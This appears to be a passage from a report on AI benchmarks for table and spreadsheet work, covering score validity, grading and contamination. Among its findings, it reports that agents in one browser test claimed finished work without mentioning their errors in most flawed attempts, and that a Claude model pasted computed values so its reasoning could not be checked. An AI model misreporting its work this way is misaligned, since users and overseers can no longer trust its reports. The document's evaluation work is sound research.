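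The sheet often doesn't determine a single formula. Below the shop's four totals, a user might want their sum, their average or the largest one, and nobody can tell which without a label. Chen and colleagues write that even people may not be able to guess the formula in the "Brown" example without knowing what the user intends. More than 43% of the real spreadsheet formulas they examined use several functions, which makes an exact guess even harder.

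Their own system, Auto-Formula, therefore looks for information elsewhere. It searches the company's other files for a similar sheet, finds the cell in the corresponding place and adapts its formula. In the "Brown" example, it finds a longer sheet with `=COUNTIF(C6:C350,C354)` and replaces the references with those that fit the new sheet. MMTU's questions come from the same four test sets, but GPT-5 sees only the sheet in question. These are the percentages of formulas that each got right:

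| Company | Auto-Formula, with access to other sheets | GPT-5, with one sheet |
|---|---|---|
| PGE | 93 | 11.6 |
| Enron | 62 | 16.3 |
| Texas Instruments | 45 | 17.9 |
| Cisco | 42 | 22.4 |
| Average | 60 | 17.0 |

GPT-5 does worst at PGE, where Auto-Formula does best, and their scores rank the four companies in exactly opposite orders. With so few companies, that could be a coincidence. But PGE's results show that formulas can be almost impossible to guess from one sheet and still easy to find in the company's other files.

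An earlier experiment by Chen and colleagues also suggests that missing information is a large part of the problem. They tested GPT-4 with various prompts on 180 of the formulas. It got at most 4.4% right without examples, and up to 23.9% when the prompt included formulas from similar sheets. Auto-Formula got 80% right on the same sample, so GPT-4 was not making full use of the information it had. GPT-4 could also take only about 4,000 tokens, too few for many sheets with several tables.

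GPT-5's score of 17.0% therefore measures how often it guesses another person's exact formula from incomplete information, not how often it writes a correct formula when a user tells it what to calculate. GPT-5-Chat scored 8.1%, which suggests that reasoning helps with such guesses. But nobody appears to have measured how many of these formulas an experienced accountant could guess, so it is unclear how far GPT-5 is from the best possible score. Running the predicted formulas and comparing their values with those of the originals would at least stop equivalent answers from counting as errors.

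### Language models against hand-built systems

In *PBE Meets LLM*, Zhang and Park (2025) tested whether programs that models infer from an example also work on new tables. They gave the model an input table and the desired output, asked it to write a function, and ran that function on tables that were not in the prompt. They compared the models with two older systems that search for a program: Foofah, which reshapes tables, and Microsoft's Prose, which includes methods for text. Their score is the average share of correct cells in a row, so it gives partial credit.

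Each of the older systems did well mainly on the kind of problem it was designed for. Prose scored 95% on its own problems but at most 29% on the four sets of table problems that Foofah's designers had collected. Foofah scored between 67% and 100% on those four sets and 30% on Prose's problems. GPT-4o did reasonably well on both kinds and scored 79.7% overall, compared with 57.1% for Foofah and 47.3% for Prose.

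*Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* cites a 2024 study by Li and Ellis that found language models performed much worse than hand-engineered systems. The two findings are compatible, since even in Zhang and Park's tests no GPT-4o variant matched Prose on Prose's own problems. The best overall result, 86.3%, came from using Foofah first and GPT-4o when Foofah failed.

Small differences in these results mean little. For one variant of GPT-4o, the printed overall average is 78.6%, which is lower than any of the five scores it averages (81.3% to 87.6%). The models are also old, and no results from late-2026 models on these table problems seem to be public.

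The errors are more informative than the averages. In one problem, the task was to collect the amounts for an item into a single row. The example had these four rows (without their empty columns):

| Item | Number | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 001-001 | 1 | $- |
| 001-001 | 2 | $- |
| 001-001 | 3 | $7,664.25 |
| 001-001 | 4 | $- |

The desired output was the item followed by the four amounts. GPT-4o's program used the number in the second column as each amount's position in the output list. This works as long as the numbers run from 1 to 4. In the test table they were 2, 4, 6, 8 and 9, so the program crashed when it reached a position beyond the end of its list. The intended program ignores the numbers and keeps the amounts in order. Zhang and Park report that 87% of the test cases with this kind of ambiguity failed.

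They also let GPT-4o run its program on the example and correct it if the output was wrong. This can catch ordinary coding errors, but it could not have helped here, because the faulty program produced the right output for the example. GPT-4o would have had to check whether the numbers are always consecutive, or at least write a program that doesn't assume they are.

Another problem, extracting the years in which authors had died, required the general knowledge that a recorded death cannot be in the future. GPT-4o's program read the "65" in "2-Dec-65" as 2065, although the example had shown "62" becoming 1962.

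### Data instead of a description

General code benchmarks such as HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, usually describe the task in words. *GP and LLMs for Program Synthesis* (2025) found that most research on program writing with language models also does this, and that fewer studies use input-output examples.

Both kinds of test can run a program on inputs the model has not seen, but they differ in how they specify the correct output. A description such as "write the surname first, and ignore additions such as Jr. or II" already covers Ken McMillan. A model given only "Ada Byron" and "Byron, A." has to consider what other names the column might contain. A good score on HumanEval shows that a model can turn a stated rule into code, but not that it can infer the rule from examples.

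*CodeARC* (2025) tests this second skill with general functions instead of tables. A model gets a few input-output pairs from a hidden function and must write code that reproduces it. The model can also choose new inputs and see what the function returns, which is like asking a user to convert another name. It can check its code with a tool that searches for inputs where the code and the hidden function give different outputs.

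*Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* describes an algorithm that chooses which inputs to ask about to narrow down the candidate programs. On CodeARC, it raised accuracy for most of the models tested, by up to 22 percentage points, while needing up to 10.5 fewer examples than a model working on its own. MMTU doesn't let a model ask for another example, so its scores on these tasks may underestimate what the same model could do for a user who answers questions.

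## Spreadsheet work: SpreadsheetBench, its successor and tests on professional workbooks

Once a model has found the right formula, the formula still has to go into a file that other people use. Suppose the invented shop's workbook has a sheet called `Orders`, with the four totals in cells D2 to D5 and their sum, 107, in D6. A second sheet, `Summary`, calculates the 20% tax on that sum:

```
=Orders!D6*0.2
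```

A model now has to add order 105, which came to 50. It writes the order in row 6 and puts the new sum, 157, in D7. If it doesn't update the tax formula on the other sheet, that formula still points to D6, which now holds the new order, and displays 10 instead of 31.40. No error message appears, and a model asked only for the total would have answered correctly.

A grader of spreadsheet work therefore has to check cells that the request didn't mention, as well as cells that the model should have left alone. It also has to check whether the model entered a formula or a fixed number. If the model types 157 into D7 instead of a formula, the value is correct at first but won't update when someone corrects an order.

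### Forum questions with three test files

*SpreadsheetBench* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the first widely used test of this kind, contains 912 solved questions from four Excel forums and blogs. GPT-4 condensed each discussion into one instruction, which annotators then checked. The instructions average 86 words, because people who ask for help often describe what they have already tried. More than a third of the spreadsheets have several tables on one sheet, and 43% have tables with nested, incomplete or missing headers.

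The annotators specified which cells the answer had to go in, such as D2 to D6. They also made two altered copies of most files to create awkward cases, such as an empty cell that should contain a zero. Most questions therefore have three test files, and the total is 2,729. A model writes one program per question, and the graders run it on each file. This catches programs that work only on the data the model saw, which a text-to-SQL test with a single database can miss.

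Ma and colleagues calculate two scores. If question i has tᵢ test files and the program gets pᵢ of them right, the scores for N questions are

soft score = (1/N) × Σ pᵢ/tᵢ

hard score = (1/N) × Σ 1[pᵢ = tᵢ]

The soft score gives partial credit, while the hard score counts a question only if all its files are right. A model that gets all three files right on one question and two of three on another has a soft score of 83% and a hard score of 50%.

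GPT-4o scored 18% (soft) and 15% (hard). Microsoft's Copilot in Excel scored 20% (soft) on a small sample that the researchers tested by hand. Four Excel experts, who had to write formulas or macros, scored 71.33% (soft) and 62% (hard). They answered only 50 questions, so either figure could be off by more than ten points.

### The 400 questions of the Verified subset

Faulty questions may partly explain why experts failed on more than a quarter of the test files. Grading compares cells, so each question needs exactly one right result, but some forum questions don't specify how to treat special cases or write a date. Others involve functions such as `TODAY()`, whose value changes every day, or formatting that the grading program can't check.

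*SpreadsheetBench Verified* (2025) describes how Shortcut, a company that makes a spreadsheet agent, repaired the benchmark with the original researchers. Shortcut first ran its agent several times on each question. People looked early at questions where the agent repeatedly gave the same answer and failed, since the gold answer might be wrong. Hired specialists then reviewed every question. They and Shortcut's staff changed 382 questions and removed 216 that could not be repaired, together about two-thirds of the benchmark. The SpreadsheetBench researchers dropped another 296 as too easy after trying them on a simple agent, which left 400.

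Shortcut's agent averaged 86% on these 400 questions over four runs and solved 98.2% of them at least once. Shortcut reasonably takes the second figure as evidence that the questions now have clear answers. But the same agent had helped decide which questions people examined first, so the subset may favor it over competitors' agents.

The questions themselves may also limit scores on the original benchmark. An agent that solved 86% of the 400 questions, all 296 easy ones and none of the 216 that the reviewers removed would score 70% on the full set. This estimate is rough, because an agent might pass some of the removed questions and fail some of the 382 others in their original wording. But it suggests that many of the failures at around 70% come from problems with the questions.

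### Who measured the scores

Scores on the full set have indeed risen slowly since reaching that level:

| System | Score (%) | Questions | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18.35 | All 912 | Ma and colleagues |
| Copilot in Excel | 20.00 | About 5% of them | Ma and colleagues |
| Best system by December 2025 | 68.9 | Presumably all 912 | Shortcut |
| Gemini in Sheets | 70.48 | All 912 | Google |
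| WPS AI | 73.46 | All 912 | Sina |
| Shortcut's agent | 86 | The 400 in Verified | Shortcut |
| Excel experts | 71.33 | 50 | Ma and colleagues |

Google announced its own product's score and described it as close to that of human experts. The score for WPS AI, an agent from the Chinese company Kingsoft Office, comes from the benchmark's leaderboard of June 16, 2026. Sina's *WPS AI表格Agent登顶国际榜单,首次超越人类专家水平* (2026), which also promotes the product with customers' success stories, reports that it is the first to pass the human level. WPS AI's two-point lead over experts who answered 50 questions is far too small to support that claim.

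According to Ma, Zhang and colleagues' *SpreadsheetBench* site, the leaderboard labels a result "verified" if the benchmark's team ran the test, using access that a company provided. Outside parties such as OpenAI and Microsoft ran the tests behind the "unverified" results. The label is unrelated to the Verified subset, so a "verified" score can cover all 912 questions.

### Business workbooks in SpreadsheetBench 2

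The forum files are small, and most questions concern a single operation. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 321 longer tasks on business workbooks. Its team includes several of the original researchers and three companies, including Shortcut. Finance professionals built complete workbooks from public company reports, then removed parts, planted errors or specified a chart to draw. Two other professionals checked that each task had one solution, using only the instruction and the input file. The team dropped about 80 of roughly 400 candidate tasks.

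An average task has 11.8 sheets and requires changes to 593.5 cells, but the types of task differ greatly. These are their sizes and the results of Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the eight models in the study:

| Type of task | Tasks | Average sheets | Average cells to change | Of these, right (%) | Tasks right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial modeling | 100 | 15.3 | 1,164.5 | 89.69 | 34.00 |
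| Debugging | 100 | 21.1 | 656.6 | 50.38 | 12.00 |
| Filling in templates | 97 | 1.2 | 65.7 | 91.97 | 52.58 |
| Charts | 24 | 1.7 | 88.3 | – | 62.50 |
| All | 321 | 11.8 | 593.5 | 77.20 | 34.89 |

Except for chart tasks, a task counts as correct only if every cell in the finished workbook has the expected value, including cells that should not change. For charts, a judge model checks a list of requirements. According to the paper, the chart scores are the average share of requirements met, but according to the website, a chart counts as correct if it scores above 70. The website is probably right, because all eight models' chart scores correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 24.

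All-or-nothing scoring gives no credit for much of the correct work in financial modeling. Claude got 34 of the 100 tasks entirely right and averaged 89.69% for single cells, so it must have got about 84% of the cells right on average in the other 66 tasks. A workbook with that score might need one correction or might be useless, because a single wrong formula can cause errors in hundreds of cells that depend on it.

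On the debugging tasks it failed, Claude got only about 44% of the cells right by the same calculation, so strict scoring is not the main problem there. The instructions for debugging tasks don't say where the errors are or what kind to look for. The hardest errors to repair were the most visible ones, formulas that display a message such as `#REF!`. No model repaired much more than a fifth of the affected cells. Excel puts `#REF!` in place of the lost reference, so the model has to work out what the formula once referred to.

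Claude failed in a different way on a bank modeling task that required filling six groups of empty cells. It wrote formulas from general knowledge, such as equity divided by the number of shares. These were correct in principle but referred to the wrong rows of the workbook, and only 4.1% of the cells were correct. In an automated review of Claude's failures, the most common causes were examining the workbook too little and choosing the wrong cells to change.

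In September, *从表格到教育医疗，国产垂类AI正跑赢国际大厂？* (Zhang Zhifeng, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site Guancha, reported that WPS AI had taken first place on the leaderboard with 50.86%. The article compares this score with those of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro from the March 2026 tests. The benchmark is therefore less difficult than it looked in the spring, but the comparison doesn't show that a specialized product beats the general models of late 2026. The new score doesn't correspond to a whole number of the 321 tasks, so it may have been calculated differently from the older ones.

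### Building a financial model from the start

SpreadsheetBench 2 provides most of each workbook's structure. Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* that analysts often have to design that structure themselves. They had already tested this kind of work in *MBABench* (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, 2026), whose reference solutions contain on average about 33 times as many cells as SpreadsheetBench's.

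The earlier study describes two flawed workbooks whose values were correct, so a grader that compares values would have passed both. In one task, a version of Claude had to simulate trades over more than 1,000 rows. It calculated the results elsewhere and pasted the numbers into the sheet, so nobody could have checked the reasoning or changed an assumption. In another task, Claude added up the wrong four quarters and still got the expected value because the quarterly figures were so similar.

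The new benchmark, MBABench-2.0, has 101 tasks and 129 criteria for accuracy and quality. For example, formulas must contain no typed-in numbers, and one cell must control all the dates. To pass a task, an agent must get every final answer right and violate no more than eight of the other criteria. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, passed 16% of the tasks.

One task is to forecast a company's accounts for each of 3,653 days, which would take an experienced person about nine hours. Some costs are given as a daily average, but the company pays them only from Monday to Friday. A cost that averages $100 a day must appear as $140 on each weekday. An agent that enters $100 records $500 a week instead of $700, and the error carries over into the cash balance of every later day. Of the more than 20 agents, only Claude Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's Cowork product answered all 130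 questions about the finished financial model correctly. It still failed the task, partly because its workbook had a fixed ten-year timeline that a user could not easily extend.

Wrong answers in the benchmark came mostly from misread instructions (44%) and poor professional judgment (28%). Another 11% came from mistakes in carrying out a clear instruction. The strongest agents made far fewer technical errors than weaker ones, but they still misread instructions.

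The harness also affects the results. The same model had very different pass rates in a chat product, a coding tool and an Excel add-in, although the accuracy of its numbers changed little. In the earlier study, agents inside Excel tended to type in results where they should have used formulas. A pass rate on such a test therefore measures the product at least as much as the model.

### Three missed leases

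People also ask questions about workbooks somebody else built. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) tests this with 70 requests from professionals in 13 fields, including construction, healthcare and law. All three researchers work at Surge AI, which supplies data for training and testing models. An agent gets a complete workbook or CSV file, tools such as Python, and up to an hour. The grader scores the agent's text answer and ignores any files the agent creates, so the benchmark tests how well agents read workbooks rather than edit them.

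The requests are brief and usually don't specify where to look. One includes the question "What is the location and the cabinet number of the DC auxiliary power cabinet." The cabinet's label appears only in a diagram pasted onto a sheet, so a program that reads just the cells cannot find it.

Each of the 70 tasks has 3 to 30 criteria, 791 in total. In 39 tasks, at least one criterion requires the answer to include every item in a set and another forbids extra items. A judge model, which can open the file, checks the answer against each criterion. An attempt passes only if it meets all of them.

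In one task, a user who is forecasting rents asks for a table of "tenancies with discounts ending or actionable breaks". A break is a clause that lets someone end a lease early. Nine leases belong in the table:

| | Leases | In the answer of Muse Spark 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| A rent discount is ending | 6 | All 6 |
| Only the tenant's right to a break applies | 3 | None |
| Neither condition applies | – | None |

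Muse Spark 1.3, a model from Meta, applied the first half of the condition but overlooked the second. It listed six of the nine tenants, and everything it listed was right, including the estimated rents in dollars. With precision of 6/6 and recall of 6/9, its F1 would be 0.8, but under the strict rule the attempt scores zero. The zero is fair here, because a landlord who relied on the table would not know that three more tenants could leave.

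The missing leases were on a separate sheet named `BreakClauses`. A filter hid one of them, but a Python program still reads hidden rows. An agent that had listed all the sheets and checked each half of the request could have found all three. Garre and colleagues found similar omissions in the three other failures they describe. GPT-6 Astra, for example, found three of eight codes in a medical data dictionary, although all eight were in the same file.

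Gemini 4 Argon had the highest pass rate of the 20 model configurations (38.3%), followed by Claude Opus 5.5 (30.3%). The median was 19.3%. With 70 tasks, the best score has a margin of error of about 11 points either way, so the order of the leading models is uncertain. The scores leave out attempts that ran out of time or ended in a technical error, which may make some agents look more reliable than they are.

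### Office tasks in a browser

*Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) tested agents on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. The agents saw only screenshots and worked with clicks and keystrokes. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 all scored 98%, so office work looks almost solved on this test.

In one illustration of the method, a small table of supplies lacks the total for June. The agent has to add 130, 52 and 18, enter 200 in cell C5 and save the file. A program then checks the saved file item by item and gives partial credit. The real tasks are longer, and most have a limit of 120 turns, but each comes with a short brief and the files to edit. The main difficulty is supposed to be operating the software, but five of the seven models that Artificial Analysis examined closely lost no points to errors in clicking,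 typing or saving.

Most of the remaining errors came from misreading the screen. With code tools instead of a browser, the top models scored 2 to 3 points higher at a third to half of the cost. The agents were poor at noticing their own mistakes. In 349 of the 400 finished attempts that lost points, the agent reported that the work was done and mentioned no problem.

### Why the same model scores 98% and 30%

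Claude Opus 5.5 scored 98% on the browser tasks and 30.3% on GDP.xlsx. The tests differ both in how their makers chose the tasks and in what they count as success:

| Test | Where the tasks come from | Condition for success | Best score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench 2 | Complete workbooks with parts removed or errors added | Every cell matches | 50.86 |
| MBABench-2.0 | New financial models designed by experts | All answers right, at most eight other violations | 16 |
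| GDP.xlsx | Professional work on which models had failed | Every criterion met | 38.3 |
| Browser office tasks | Short briefs for editing Office files | Partial credit for each item | 98 |

Strict grading can lower a score sharply. On MBABench-2.0, Poeltl and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's coding tool 90.1 out of 100 with partial credit, but no agent passed more than 16% of the tasks. Partial credit also inflates the scores of weak work. An agent that returned the input file unchanged would earn about 50 points, because many criteria concern layout that the file already has.

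GDP.xlsx has the same problem. About a third of its criteria forbid a particular mistake or apply only if the answer mentions something, so an empty reply would meet them. Strict grading avoids this, but it also makes long lists of criteria hard to pass. With 11 criteria, the average in GDP.xlsx, an agent that met each one independently 92% of the time would pass only 40% of its attempts. But one oversight often violates several criteria at once, so the best model's rate per criterion is probably below 92%.

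Strict grading would barely change Claude Opus 5.5's score on the browser tasks. It lost points on only two of the 52 tasks, both of which require following a drawn line. Even if it never completed those two, it would pass the other 50, or 96%. Most of the gap between its two scores must therefore come from differences between the tasks, or from how much partial credit it would earn on GDP.xlsx.

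The choice of tasks lowers the GDP.xlsx scores by design, because each professional started from a piece of work on which leading models had already failed. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses and to keep a test useful as models improve. But a pass rate of 38.3% is therefore weak evidence of how often a model would succeed on an ordinary request.

Suppose an office makes 1,000 requests and a model fails on 100 of them. The model would score zero on a benchmark built only from those 100. If a newer model solves 38 of them and still handles the other 900, it scores 38% on the benchmark and about 94% on the office's work. The real proportion of hard requests is unknown and could be much higher than the 10% assumed here.

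Selecting tasks by failure can also distort comparisons between models. If the professionals mostly used one company's models, the benchmark would test that company's weaknesses more than its competitors'. Some failures are also due to chance, and the same model might succeed on a second attempt. Others may come from an unfair task. Garre and colleagues put every task through three rounds of review but report no human score, so it is unclear how often a competent colleague would meet every criterion, including those that go beyond the literal request.

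Artificial Analysis similarly tried to make its browser tasks harder by changing them until a model failed, but none of its attempts produced fair tasks that separated the best models by their ability to use a browser. This suggests that these models now have little trouble operating Office but still struggle to find every relevant lease in an unfamiliar workbook. Estimating how often an agent can do a typical office's spreadsheet work would require testing it on a random sample of real requests, including easy ones.

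## What a score over many table tasks says about a model

Construct validity is the degree to which a test result is evidence of the ability in question. It determines whether a model's score of 70% on a benchmark of 25 table tasks supports the conclusion that the model is fairly good at working with tables. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 53.4% of the papers presented any evidence that their benchmark was valid in this sense.

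The cases so far give some reason to doubt an average over 25 tasks, because averaging would cancel the distortions in individual scores only by luck. GPT-5's 98% on entity matching overstates its ability because most pairs don't match. Wrong gold answers distort its 71% on text-to-SQL, and missing information holds down its 17% on formula prediction.

### How much each task counts

MMTU's overall score is the plain mean of the 25 task scores. Six of its ten categories have three tasks each, three have two, and text-to-SQL is a category of its own. GPT-5's overall score therefore follows from its category scores:

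(3 × (64.8 + 52.1 + 51.1 + 61.2 + 91.6 + 63.1) + 2 × (76.0 + 89.5 + 92.9) + 71.1) / 25 = 69.6

If the ten categories counted equally instead, the score would be 71.3. Text-to-SQL would make up 10% of the result, up from 4%, and the six larger categories, where GPT-5 averages 64%, would count for less. Neither weighting is more correct. Weighting by the number of questions would shift the weights again, since entity matching has 15% of the questions but only 4% of the official weight.

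These are the averages for some of the models on MMTU's leaderboard. The last column leaves out the two tasks on finding a cell in a large table.

| Model | Mean of 25 tasks (official) | Mean of 10 categories | Mean of 23 tasks, without cell lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 71.3 | 67.6 |
| o3 | 69.1 | 70.7 | 67.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 66.7 | 68.9 | 64.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.5 | 68.3 | 64.9 |
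| GPT-5-Chat | 57.7 | 59.7 | 57.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 47.8 | 50.8 | 46.0 |
| Mistral Large | 44.6 | 45.5 | 48.1 |

GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro swap ranks without the cell lookup tasks, but the gap between them is smaller than the stated error of one point per score in both cases, so the scores don't distinguish the two models. The change is larger at the bottom of the ranking, where OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b leads Mistral Large by 3.2 points on the official score but trails it by 2.1 points without the lookup tasks. Mistral Large scores only 4.8% on those tasks.

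A task's influence on the ranking also depends on how far apart the models are on it. Cell lookup makes up 8% of the official score but accounts for 2.7 of the 11.9 points (23%) between GPT-5 and GPT-5-Chat. Text-to-SQL makes up 4% of the score but accounts for only 0.03 points, because the two models do almost equally well on it. A benchmark that weights its tasks equally can therefore produce a ranking that depends mostly on a few of them.

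Still, changing the weights can't reverse every comparison. GPT-5 beats GPT-5-Chat in all ten categories, so it would rank higher under any weighting. One model leads in every category in only 6 of the 36 pairs among the nine best models, though many of the other pairs would change order only under an odd choice of weights.

Users can also weight the tasks to suit their own work. For a company that mostly merges and cleans lists, the eight tasks on matching, cleaning and joins may be the ones that matter. GPT-5 averages 72.5% on these, while GPT-5-Chat averages 68.9% at less than a third of the cost per question. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the parts of a composite ability separately, which MMTU does by publishing its category scores. Those scores are more useful than the total for choosing between two models.

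### The tasks that are missing

As Xing and colleagues acknowledge, MMTU leaves out summarization and multi-turn conversations, so its 25 tasks are not a representative sample of what people do with tables.

Many benchmarks have similar gaps. Of those that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 12.3% relied entirely on readily available datasets, and another 27.0% relied on them in part. They illustrate the risk with a benchmark made from a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The examiners chose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score is weak evidence of skill with larger numbers.

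Research problems can bring similar restrictions into a table benchmark. MMTU's error detection questions show only one column, so they can't include errors that can be found only by comparing columns, such as a postcode that belongs to a different city. Someone checking a real customer list would want to find those errors too.

GPT-5's overall score of 69.6% on MMTU depends on which tasks the benchmark includes, so it is not the share of table work that GPT-5 can do. Adding ten of the missing tasks would lower the score to 61% if GPT-5 averaged 40% on them, or raise it to 75% if it averaged 90%.

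The missing tasks may well be harder for models than the included ones. Companies train reasoning models partly by automatically rewarding correct answers, which is easiest on tasks with one right answer. If that training helps less with summaries or open-ended requests, a benchmark without such tasks will overstate how well models work with tables. This is only a guess, and scores on the missing tasks might instead be higher, because a judge may grade a summary more leniently than a program grades a formula.

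MMTU is closer to real work than most benchmarks. Bean and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of the benchmarks they reviewed used complete real-world tasks, and they give writing a SQL query for a user's question as an example of such a task. MMTU's tables are also real. Missing tasks distort comparisons between models less than they distort the scores themselves, provided that models that do well on the included tasks also do well on the missing ones.

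### Tables that models have seen before

Many of MMTU's source datasets have been public for years, so models may have been trained on them. Researchers have shown that this happens with well-known tables, but they mostly studied tables from machine learning courses and competitions, not those in MMTU.

*Elephants Never Forget* (Bordt, Nori and colleagues, 2024) tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had memorized public tables by giving them part of a table and asking for the exact continuation. Both models could continue the opening rows of six popular tables that had been online since before 2021. For four of the six, there was also evidence that the models knew rows from the middle, and GPT-4 could reproduce all of Iris, a classic table of flower measurements. The researchers found no sign of memorization for five tables that were newer or had been harder to obtain. One older table in this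 group required registration before download, which may have kept it out of the training data.

The researchers then measured whether memorization raises scores. After seeing 20 solved examples, the models had to predict one column from the others, such as whether a Titanic passenger survived. GPT-4 was right 96% of the time on the original Titanic table. Its accuracy fell to 82% when the researchers changed a few digits and disguised names and ticket numbers, and to 80% when they also renamed the columns and rounded the values. Logistic regression, a simple statistical method, scored 79%. Without the altered versions, GPT-4 would have looked far better than logistic regression.

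The Titanic table is an extreme case. Across five memorized tables, GPT-4 scored about 6 points lower on average on the rewritten versions than on the originals. Most of that drop came from Titanic and a table on wine. On the five unfamiliar tables, the same changes made no significant difference.

A newer test uses multiple-choice questions with five options, so the model does not have to recite anything. In *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025) either showed the model a real row with a few values hidden and had it choose the right ones, or had it pick out the real row when shown alongside four altered copies. They count a table as contaminated for a model if the model does significantly better than random guessing.

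By this rule, they found contamination in four of eight public tables, including Titanic and Adult, a table of census data. Tests like those of Bordt and colleagues had found almost no sign of it for Adult in the same open models. But beating random guessing is weak evidence that a model has seen a table, because even a person who had never seen the Titanic passenger list could guess that a first-class passenger had paid a high fare. Silvestri and colleagues also compare the models with baselines that use the frequency of each value, and regard beating those as stronger evidence. On Titanic, these frequencies alone did not explain the models' advantage.

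Larger models showed clearer signs of contamination. If this holds generally, contamination can distort comparisons between models as well as raise scores overall. Silvestri and colleagues did not measure how much contamination adds to a benchmark score, and few other researchers check for it. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) looked at papers on language models built for tables and found only one that explicitly addressed the problem.

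In *SPENCE*, Safarzadeh, Patel and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 rewrite each text-to-SQL question in ten ways and ranked the versions by how much their grammar differed from the original. A model that has memorized a question rather than understood it should do worse as the wording moves further from the original. On Spider, released in 2018, all six models lost more than 10 to 15 percentage points on the versions that differed most. On BIRD, released in 2023, accuracy hardly changed.

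Contamination of the older benchmark could explain this pattern, but so could the rewriting. In a check of 100 Spider questions, people judged just over 85% of the new versions equivalent to the originals, so some of the lost points may come from questions whose meaning had changed. That share did not vary with distance, however, so changed meanings don't explain the steady decline. GPT-5 was also given the gold query while rewriting, so it may have made vague questions clearer. That would help most on BIRD, which has many ambiguous questions, and could hide a loss there.

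How much memorization affects MMTU scores is unknown. Having seen a table is often not enough to answer a question about it, since the instructions are new and the answer may be in a separate research file. GPT-5 scored 17% on error detection and formula prediction, which shows that it had not memorized most of those answers. Memorization is more likely to raise scores on filling in missing values, because a model that remembers a Wikipedia table can recall the deleted cell. Researchers could test for this with the method Bordt and colleagues used, altering a few values in MMTU's tables and checking whether scores drop.

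### Models that can run code

MMTU puts each table into the prompt as text, but many products let a model run programs on the data. In Python, finding the value in row 30 and column 12 takes a single line:

```
table.iloc[29, 11]
```

If GPT-5 and GPT-5-Chat both got full marks on the lookup tasks this way, their overall scores would be 70.2% and 60.9%, and the gap between them would shrink from 11.9 to 9.2 points. Code would presumably change the scores on other tasks too.

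In *SLEUTHBENCH*, Jia, Remond-Tiedrez and colleagues (2026) tested what remains difficult when a model never has to read the table. They took six public tables of 1,000 rows each, on subjects such as housing and bicycle rental, and changed the data to hide a new pattern in them. For example, they might alter the number of rentals so that it rises with humidity up to a point and then falls. The model has to find which column has this effect and where the peak is.

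A separate program checks that the hidden pattern is visible in the finished table and that no other pattern competes with it. In the rentals example, it would sort the rows into five equal groups by humidity and check that average rentals peak in the right group. Another program calculates the reference answer. A model cannot answer from memory of the original table alone, and new random choices produce new questions when the old ones become too well known.

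The questions fall into two families. Those on data quality ask what is wrong with a table, and those on feature contributions ask how its columns affect an outcome. Each of the six models answered 140 questions with a Python tool. These are the percentages of fully correct answers:

| Model | All questions | Feature contributions | Data quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.0 | 71.9 | 86.8 |
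| GPT-5.6 Terra | 70.0 | 51.6 | 85.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 67.1 | 45.3 | 85.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60.7 | 34.4 | 82.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.3 | 29.7 | 84.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 50.7 | 18.8 | 77.6 |

The models score within 10 points of one another on data quality but up to 53 points apart on feature contributions, so feature contributions largely determine the ranking. Python looks up values without error, so lookup can't be the obstacle. The models have to decide which columns to examine and which statistical method to use, so the wording of a question matters. On feature contributions, they got 51.0% right when the question used statistical terms and 32.8% when it described the same problem as a business concern.

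Some failures may come from the grading. When a task asks for a peak, the answer has to be within 5% of a value that the researchers calculate by fitting two curves and averaging their peaks. An agent that fits a different but reasonable curve could give an answer outside that range, particularly if the peak is broad.

Jia and colleagues also gave the models ready-made statistics and fitted curves, which they call the Empirical Layer. This raised accuracy on feature contributions from 41.9% to 68.0% but did not change accuracy on data quality. The researchers, several of whom work at the firm Intelligible, designed both the layer and the test. The layer's curves show the kind of effect hidden in the test, so the gain is probably larger than it would be on an independent test. Still, the gain suggests that the models can often recognize a pattern once somebody has plotted the right columns.

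SleuthBench also shows that a category's name can be a poor guide to what its questions test. The models tested on it got 83.8% on data quality, while GPT-5 got 17% on error detection in MMTU. Newer models and the Python tool explain some of the difference, but the questions also differ greatly. In one SleuthBench question, the model is told that a yes-or-no column already marks the records for review and has to identify that column. In MMTU, a model has to search a column for errors that may not exist, without knowing what kind to look for.

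A score without tools is still useful, because some assistants can't run code and no library function can determine whether "Omayra" is a misspelling or a first name. Code can even lower scores. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored about half as much on scientific tables with Python as it did by reading them. But tests with and without tools measure different abilities, and a buyer needs the one that matches the product. Bean and colleagues discuss a similar problem with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems whose creators gave their own model a calculator. They recommend making such a tool part of the benchmark, so that scores don't depend on which testers provide one.

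### What a table score adds to a general score

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, compared model rankings on 17 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories. A table benchmark may therefore mostly repeat what a general score shows.

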